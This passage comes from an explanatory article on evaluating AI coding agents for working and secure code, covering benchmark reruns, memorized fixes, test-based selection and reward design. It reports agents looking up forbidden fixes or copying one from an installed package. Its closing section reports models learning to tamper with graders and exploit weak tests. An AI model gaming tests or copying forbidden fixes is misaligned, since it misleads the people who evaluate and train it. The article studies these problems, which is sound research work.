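| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 59% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

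The share of tasks with working and secure code rose almost fivefold, but more than half of the best agents' working solutions still failed a security test. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, of which 67 were secure. A company that wanted only the 67 would have to review all 156. Haynes estimates that this review would cost about $7,800, at half an hour per solution and $100 an hour, compared with $672 for running the agent.

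Fable 5.1 avoided one flaw by reading code elsewhere in the project. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, once served its error log at an address that anyone on the network could open without logging in. According to *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), no other combination had solved this task securely. Fable 5.1 read the code that handles logins and the code that serves fixed files, and found that these files bypass the login check. It then served the log through a page that requires a login. A test that logged in and fetched the log would have passed on both the secure and the insecure version.

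### Why the scores differ between reruns

The agent program can matter as much as the model. Compagna reported in *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 scored 72.6% for working code and 29% for working and secure code with Cursor's agent program. These scores were 12.8 and 10 points higher than with Claude Code. Part of the difference may come from Fable 5 hitting the time limit unusually often under Claude Code.

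GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 84.9% of tasks in Cursor and 62.6% in Codex, but the share of tasks where its code was both working and secure was almost the same, at 24.0% and 22.4%. Nearly all of the extra working solutions in Cursor were insecure, so anyone comparing the two by functional tests alone would greatly overestimate the benefit of switching to Cursor.

The set of tasks differs too. Compagna describes runs on the older set of 200 tasks, with some left out of the score because their security tests require details that an agent is very unlikely to guess. Endor Labs' percentages fit a total of 179 scored tasks. If Fable 5.1 had failed all 21 others, its 67 secure solutions would be 33.5% of the full set instead of 37.4%. Zhao and colleagues rewrote tests to deal with the same problem, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

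A scoring error affected some early reruns. The grading program counted failed tests without checking which ones had failed. In a task from Pillow, an image library, it allowed three failures because some tests were known to fail anyway. One solution failed two tests and so counted as secure, even though one of the two was the only security test. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports the error and describes a new method that checks each security test individually.

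### Remembered security fixes

As with SWE-bench, the fixes behind SusVibes may have been in the models' training data. Compagna gives an example from Plone, a system for managing websites. The agent's patch contained the developers' comment about which file types a browser may display "for security reasons", along with their lists of allowed and forbidden types. None of this was in the task description. Other patches included the official number of a vulnerability that had not been mentioned to the agent.

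Endor Labs forbids agents from recovering an existing fix by any means. An automatic process flags suspicious solutions, a language model judges each one, and the company counts confirmed cases as failures. By June 2026 it had confirmed 182 cases. In 137 of them, the agent had remembered the fix. In some of the others, it had looked up the fix on the web or in the project's history. In one case, the agent found a repaired copy of the Mako library among the project's installed packages and copied the function from it character for character.

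Compagna published scores for three models with the remembered fixes counted and with them removed:

| Model (in Claude Code) | Works, counted | Works, removed | Works and is secure, counted | Works and is secure, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.1% | 60.3% | 31.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.2% | 73.7% | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.9% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 37.4% |

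Opus 5 leads on security if memorized fixes count, but Fable 5.1 leads if they are excluded. Memorization raises the security score in particular because the memorized code is the repaired version. Across 179 scored tasks, Endor Labs removed 33 of Opus 5's working solutions as memorized. Of those, 25 (76%) were secure, compared with 58 (44%) of the 132 that remained.

The lower scores may be too harsh, because Opus 5 might have solved some of those 33 tasks without remembering the fix. But the process can also miss a remembered fix if the model writes it in new code. Compagna says the company is considering renaming and restructuring the projects to make models less likely to recognise them.

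In November, removals had an even larger effect on the score of Claude Fable 5.2. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the company removed 63 of the model's solutions because it judged that the model had remembered them. The model's score for working code was 64.8%, 22 points below Fable 5.1's, but restoring 40 of the 63 solutions would close the gap. Its rate for code that both worked and was secure was 36.9%, the same as Fable 5.1's after an earlier revision by Endor Labs.

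By these numbers, 43% of Fable 5.2's working solutions were insecure, the lowest share so far. But the removals may have cut up to a third of the tasks, so the two models' remaining solutions come from different sets of tasks. Endor Labs concludes that Fable 5.2 is cheaper and faster than Fable 5.1 but not more secure.

### Whether people would have written safer code

SusVibes cannot show that agents write less secure code than people do. In all 186 tasks, the first human-written version of the feature passed the same functional tests that agents face but fails the security tests. People therefore score 0% on security by design, and even the weakest agent scores higher.

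But the human score doesn't measure how often developers make security mistakes, because SusVibes includes only features where they made one. Suppose developers make a security mistake in 5% of the features they write. A benchmark made only from that 5% would show them failing every time. It would also leave out the other 95%, where an agent might make mistakes that the developers avoided. The results still matter to someone deciding whether to merge an agent's patch after it passes the functional tests, since a flaw is just as dangerous whoever wrote it.

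Other studies that start from known human mistakes have the same limit. Kadam describes one in which Asare and colleagues gave Copilot situations where developers had introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ code. Copilot wrote the vulnerable version more often than the fixed one, but less often than the developers, who had made the mistake in every case because the cases were chosen that way. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reconstructs the situations in which vulnerabilities arose, and according to Kadam even the best agent wrote few solutions that were both correct and secure.

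*What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, published by Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo in September 2026, makes a fairer comparison because the researchers did not choose functions for their flaws. It compares 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C. The researchers took human-written functions from open-source projects and gave each function's docstring, a short description of what it does, to models from three families (OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder), each of which wrote its own version. Static analysers then checked the human and AI-written code.

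In Python and Java, the models' code had more security warnings than the human code, and more severe ones. In C, it had fewer high-severity warnings about memory safety. The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, which may explain part of their advantage in C, since shorter code has fewer places for a memory error. Length cannot explain the Python and Java results, where the shorter code had more warnings.

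Improta and colleagues relied on static analysers, which can miss flaws and pass code that does nothing useful. The human functions also had an advantage because they came from maintained projects, where other developers may have reviewed and corrected them, while the models had only a description and could not see the rest of the project. An agent working inside the project, as in SusVibes, could find and use a function like `check_url`.

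The three model families are also older than the agents in Endor Labs' reruns, so Improta and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks from a set they had selected as prone to problems. The analysers reported security weaknesses in about a third of its solutions, mostly involving injection or code that runs concurrently. Because of how the tasks were selected, the model's ordinary code probably has fewer warnings.

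## Selecting and training on test results

Most of the studies so far used tests to grade code that a model had already written. Developers also use tests to choose which code to keep. A coding agent may try again whenever a test fails and stop at the first program that passes, and AI companies train models to write code that passes more often. A weak test suite can do more damage in these uses than in grading, because every retry gives incorrect code another chance to pass.

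### Retrying until a program passes

Suppose a model works on 1,000 tasks. Half are easy, and 80% of its attempts at them are correct. The other half are hard, and 2% of its attempts at them are correct. The tests accept all correct code and 10% of wrong code.

With one attempt per task, the model writes 410 correct programs and 590 wrong ones. All the correct ones and 59 of the wrong ones pass the tests, so 47% of the programs pass, and 87% of those are correct.

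If the model retries each task until a program passes the tests, every task eventually gets an accepted program. In an example with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, each attempt at an easy task has an 80% chance of being correct and a 2% chance of being wrong but accepted, so the accepted program is correct about 98% of the time. Each attempt at a hard task has a 2% chance of being correct and a 9.8% chance of being wrong but accepted, so the accepted program is correct only 17% of the time. Across all tasks, 57% of the accepted programs are correct.

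| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks that pass | Correct | Wrong | Accepted code that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 469 | 410 | 59 | 87% |
| 2 | 595 | 491 | 104 | 83% |
| 4 | 697 | 521 | 176 | 75% |
| 16 | 933 | 561 | 372 | 60% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 573 | 427 | 57% |

Unlimited retries solve 163 more tasks than a single attempt, but they also add 368 wrong programs that pass the same tests. The first attempt or two settle most of the easy tasks, so nearly all later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes the tests is usually wrong.

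Whether to retry depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Allowing a second attempt adds 81 correct programs and 45 wrong ones, while going from two attempts to four adds 30 correct and 72 wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts.

### Wrong patches in the search spaces of repair tools

Bug-repair programs of the 2010s also tried many edits and kept one that passed the tests. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) counted the correct and incorrect patches that two such programs, SPR and Prophet, could generate. It covered 69 of the 105 bugs from GenProg's evaluation and excluded the other 36, which turned out to be deliberate changes in functionality.

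Long and Rinard studied 16 versions of the search space, the set of patches a tool can try. For 45 of the 69 bugs, no version contained a correct patch, and for the other 24, no version contained more than four. Wrong patches that passed the tests were typically hundreds of times as common as correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times. For PHP, whose test suite was about ten times as large as any of the others, they were only tens of times as common.

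Larger search spaces included correct patches for more bugs, but the tools often fixed fewer. They had more patches to test within a 12-hour limit, and a wrong patch was more likely to pass the tests before they reached a correct one.

With the same tests, the order in which a tool tried patches affected whether the first one to pass was correct. SPR ordered its search by rules that its developers had written by hand, while Prophet had learned from human-written patches which edits to try first. In the standard search space, which contained correct patches for 19 bugs, the first patch to pass was correct for 11 bugs with SPR and 15 with Prophet.

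A modern language model's guesses are far better than either tool's, so these ratios don't apply to it. Wu and colleagues make the same point, but add that generating many patches with a language model still gives the selector more chances to encounter a wrong patch that passes the tests.

### A ceiling on retrying

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*) tested whether a weak language model could match a strong one by retrying. The researchers sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model, accepted those that passed the original tests, and checked the accepted programs with the larger HumanEval+ suite.

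Retrying can raise accuracy only so far because it doesn't change the chance that an accepted program is correct on a given task. In the worked example, unlimited attempts solve only 57% of tasks, so a better model that solves 60% on its first attempt stays ahead no matter how many times the weaker model retries. Stroebl and colleagues found that the weaker a model was, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

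One of the wrong programs had to return the positive numbers in a list. In simplified form, it did this:

```python
def get_positive(numbers):
    return [int(x) for x in numbers if x > 0]
```

The function `int` cuts off everything after the decimal point, so 2.5 becomes 2. The original tests used only whole numbers.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that most tasks were either easy or hard for a model, so the share of wrong programs rose with the number of attempts. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but gradual for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference. When they counted a wrong program as four times as harmful as a correct one was useful, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. If wrong programs were harmful enough, the best choice for some models was not to attempt the task at all.

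Their analysis assumes that tests never reject correct code, or that another attempt will pass if they do. They considered it unclear whether tests ever reject every correct solution in practice. The pylint task in SWE-bench Verified comes close, because retrying helps only if the model guesses the function name that the tests require.

### Choosing among samples in 2026

Kadam tested selection with newer models in October 2026, allowing 1, 4, 8 or 16 calls to the model per task. His main method, best-of-*n*, generates *n* programs, discards those that fail the public tests, and keeps the one with the fewest warnings from static analysers, giving serious warnings more weight.

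Taking more samples sometimes lowered the score. On HumanEval+, which has a larger test suite that the selector had no access to, Gemma 4 31B fell from 96.1% with one call to 90.9% with 16. The smaller Gemma 4 26B fell from 89.2% to 85.5%, while gpt-oss-120b rose from 81.3% to 87.0%.

Kadam attributes the losses to an imperfect selector, but weak tests alone cannot explain them. If tests accept all correct code, discarding the programs that fail can only make the remaining ones more likely to be correct. In the worked example, retrying made a pass less informative, but the number of solved tasks still rose. The losses must therefore come from another part of the procedure, probably the ranking by warnings. A program that ignores an unusual case may produce fewer warnings than one that handles it, and with 16 samples the selector has more such programs to choose from. Kadam also drew the multiple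 samples at a setting that makes output more varied, which could explain part of the drop from one call to four.

The losses may be specific to HumanEval+, where scores are already near the maximum and which the models probably saw in training. Both Gemma models did slightly better with four calls than with one on programming contests held after their training, but the differences were within the margin of error.

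Selection was nevertheless hard to beat. Kadam compared best-of-*n* with 66 published techniques for improving code, all running on Gemma 4 31B. By his point estimates, 51 improved on a single attempt in every measure they targeted. But when compared with best-of-*n* at about four calls per task, only one did better by more than the margin of error on its main measure, and 22 did worse. With 66 comparisons, one or two such wins would occur by chance. Much of the techniques' apparent gains may therefore come from giving the model more attempts.

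Selection also helped the weaker models write secure code when some of the analysers used to rank candidates looked for security flaws. Choosing the best of four candidates raised the share of BaxBench programs that were both functional and secure by about 7 to 8 points for the three open-weight models. The gain for Claude Opus 5.5 was 2 points, within the margin of error.

### How test results become a reward

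In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. When an automatic check supplies the score, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For code, the check is usually a test suite, and a program scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

A common method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. Suppose a model writes eight versions of `last_lines`, the function that returns the end of a note:

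| What the program does | Number | Test result | Reward | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the right lines and stays inside the folder | 1 | Pass | 1 | +1 |
| Returns the right lines but accepts `../passwords.txt` | 3 | Pass | 1 | +1 |
| Rejects every name containing a dot, including `shopping.txt` | 1 | Fail | 0 | −1 |
| Returns the wrong lines | 3 | Fail | 0 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each passing program scores +1 and each failing one −1. Training makes the model more likely to write each of the four passing programs, but doesn't favor the secure one, because none of the tests uses a hostile name.

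If training continues until every program passes its tests, but the proportion of passing programs that are secure stays the same, the functional-and-secure rate will double from 12.5% to 25%. The functionality-security gap will also double, from 37.5 to 75 percentage points, and 75% of passing programs will still be insecure.

Training can still change properties that the tests don't check. It can even make code less secure if the tests reject programs with strict security checks. For example, if BaxBench's functional tests were the reward, training would discourage programs that refuse short passwords such as `pass1`.

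Security can also improve along with general skill. Across the 13 models that Kadam tested, scores on new programming contests correlated with functional-and-secure rates at 0.95 on CWEval and 0.97 on BaxBench. Part of this correlation is expected, because a program has to work to count as functional and secure. The models also come from companies with different training methods, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of rewarding passed tests.

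### Errors that occur at random

A reward based on tests is wrong whenever the tests are wrong. If the tests accept a share *t* of correct programs and a share *f* of incorrect ones, correct programs receive an average reward of *t* and incorrect ones an average of *f*. Correct programs therefore receive more reward on average as long as *t* is greater than *f*. If the errors are also random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the program is correct, they mainly weaken the signal and slow learning.

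Experiments with artificial errors give broadly similar results. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with deliberately corrupted test results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the model solved 20.8% of new problems after training with uncorrupted results. When *t* − *f* was 0.3, it solved 16.0% if most errors were false rejections and 14.6% if most were false acceptances. When *t* − *f* was zero, the model learned nothing, and when it was negative, the model's performance collapsed.

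Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training tolerated more errors in test results. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the benchmark MBPP. When rewarded on correct test results, it scored 0.890 on 90 other problems, where 1 means passing every test. They then reversed the results for randomly chosen groups of answers, turning every pass in a group into a fail and every fail into a pass. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, but performance dropped substantially at 40%.

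These averages come from three to six runs per setting. At 20%, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The form of the error mattered as well as its frequency. Reversing the results in 20% of groups leaves 60% of the original push in the right direction, because the reversed groups cancel out an equal number of correct ones. When the researchers reversed the results of individual programs, an error rate of 10% lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. At that rate, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one error, so most comparisons are slightly wrong. This result comes from only two runs.

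Real test suites rarely make random errors like these. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so the same wrong program might earn a reward once and not the next time. Without a test for *n* = 0, a real suite will accept the same faulty version of `last_lines` every time. Their "clean" reward came from MBPP's own tests, which number only three per problem and have persistent gaps like this one. The experiment therefore shows how well training tolerates additional random errors, not whether those gaps do harm.

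### Errors that a model can learn

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic grading errors, which depend on what the model writes. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, where the right answer is always clear, and built specific faults into the grader.

When the grader wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as one trained with a correct grader. Wrongly accepting answers did more lasting damage. With a grader that accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly every answer earned the full reward by about step 50 of training, and the model stopped improving because the grader no longer distinguished better answers from worse ones.

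Two other graders accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it but still did most of the arithmetic correctly, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the model began to write program code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader.

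Collapse could occur even when the grader made very few mistakes at the start of training, because the model learned to produce the answers that the grader misjudged. Measuring *f* only once, before training, can therefore make training look safer than it is. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that the kind of error predicts the outcome better than the error rate does.

A weak test suite is more like the grader that accepted near misses than the ones that accepted a word, because it usually passes programs that are right on ordinary inputs and wrong on unusual ones. But its gaps differ from task to task, so a model may not learn any one habit that earns undeserved rewards on every task.

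### Training on a real test suite with gaps

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested how such gaps affect training, using 250 MBPP tasks and a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. Zhang rewarded one version of the model for passing MBPP's original tests (about three per task) and the other for passing the extra tests from MBPP+ (about 105 per task). Everything else was the same. Zhang trained each version five times for 400 steps and specified the main analysis in advance.

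Training with a larger test suite made the training score more accurate but did not noticeably improve the model. The model trained on the original tests received 8.4 points more reward, but on 292 other tasks, the model trained on the larger suite led by 0.2 points. Zhang's statistical upper limit for that lead was 0.75 points.

This is good evidence that gaps in a test suite need not ruin training, but the small gains from training limited how much harm the experiment could show. Both versions improved by only 2 to 3 points on other MBPP tasks and by less than 2 on HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.75 points could be about a third of the gain. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or much longer training.

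Zhang then examined all 2,821 cases in which the original tests had rewarded a program that failed the extra ones. The program was definitely wrong in 47.6% of them (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, such as invalid inputs or a convention that the task never stated. The share was 68.8% under an earlier set of rules for judging the cases, and it fell as people found more faulty tests. For two other small models, the shares were 45.4% and 62.8%.

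The wrong programs were concentrated in certain tasks, and Zhang could predict which tasks by testing 16 programs for each one before training. In tasks where this check had found a gap, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% in the other tasks.

The share of rewarded programs that failed did not grow during training. The models had made the same mistakes before training and showed no sign of learning to exploit gaps in the tests. GRPO helps to explain this because it gives a correct program and a wrong one the same score if both pass, so training does not favour the wrong one. It favours wrong code only when no correct program in the group passes. This happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, depending on the model.

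The same reasoning applies to insecure code that passes functional tests. It earns the same reward as secure code that also passes, but if the model never writes a secure solution to a task, every reward for that task goes to insecure code. On CWEval, even the newest flagship models had tasks where none of the working programs from 50 attempts was secure.

### Models that game their tests

Some models learn to earn rewards without doing the task. Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could tamper with the grading. In two of eight runs that used only reinforcement learning, the model learned to do so, reaching a peak of 80% to 90% of attempts. In a similar experiment by Wu and Tang, a small model eventually gamed the grader in 99.9% of attempts, and only 1.2% of its answers were correct.

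Both experiments gave models an opportunity to tamper that a well-protected grader would not, so the percentages do not describe ordinary training. But many test suites accept wrong code without any tampering. Zhang notes that in 25% to 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, another set of coding tasks, Rajan's audit found at least one wrong solution that passed the tests. An automated search for weaknesses found those solutions. A model could learn to exploit the same weaknesses, but the figures do not show whether any model has.

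Gupta and Joshi report that in tests of 13 leading models on tasks that required using tools, the share of attempts that exploited the grader ranged from zero to 22.3%. Zhang cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) showing that a model that learns to cheat can become misaligned more broadly.

### Putting security into the training

If functional tests don't directly reward secure code, a developer can add a security check to the reward. Kadam did this for the two Gemma models by rewarding programs that passed the tests and had no warnings from static analysers. The table compares the models before and after this training, using the best of four samples in both cases.

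| Measure | Gemma 4 31B, before | After | Gemma 4 26B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a security warning | 35.6% | 27.7% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Functional and secure on CWEval | 55.4% | 56.2% | 50.4% | 53.2% |
| Functional and secure on BaxBench | 40.1% | 38.2% | 37.1% | 38.5% |

The models learned to avoid warnings, but their programs did not become clearly more resistant to attacks. All the changes on CWEval and BaxBench were within the margin of error. On HumanEval+, which measures correctness, the larger model's score fell by 5.7 points and the smaller one's rose by 6.5.

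The functional tests in this reward discouraged trivial programs. In a 2025 experiment by Feng Yao and colleagues, which Kadam summarises, a model rewarded only for code quality learned to write such programs, since an analyser finds no faults in an empty program. Rewarding programs for resisting attacks as well as passing functional tests would train for security more directly, although a model could still learn to write programs that resist only the attacks in the suite.

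Training can also use examples of secure code instead of a reward. In *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2026) started with 803 pairs of programs that do the same job, one secure and one vulnerable. They trained one copy of a model to prefer the secure programs and another to prefer the vulnerable ones, and recorded how each copy's weights (its internal numbers) changed. They then added the first set of changes to the original model's weights and subtracted a multiple of the second.

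This raised the functional-and-secure rate of six small models by 2.1 to 36.0 points. The main evaluation had only 17 scenarios, all with types of weakness that also appeared in the training pairs. On 12 more scenarios with other types of weakness, the largest gain was 39.1 points, so at least some of the improvement carried over to flaws the models had not seen in training. The two versions in each pair had the same function but differed in security, which gave the models a comparison that a reward based only on functional tests leaves out.
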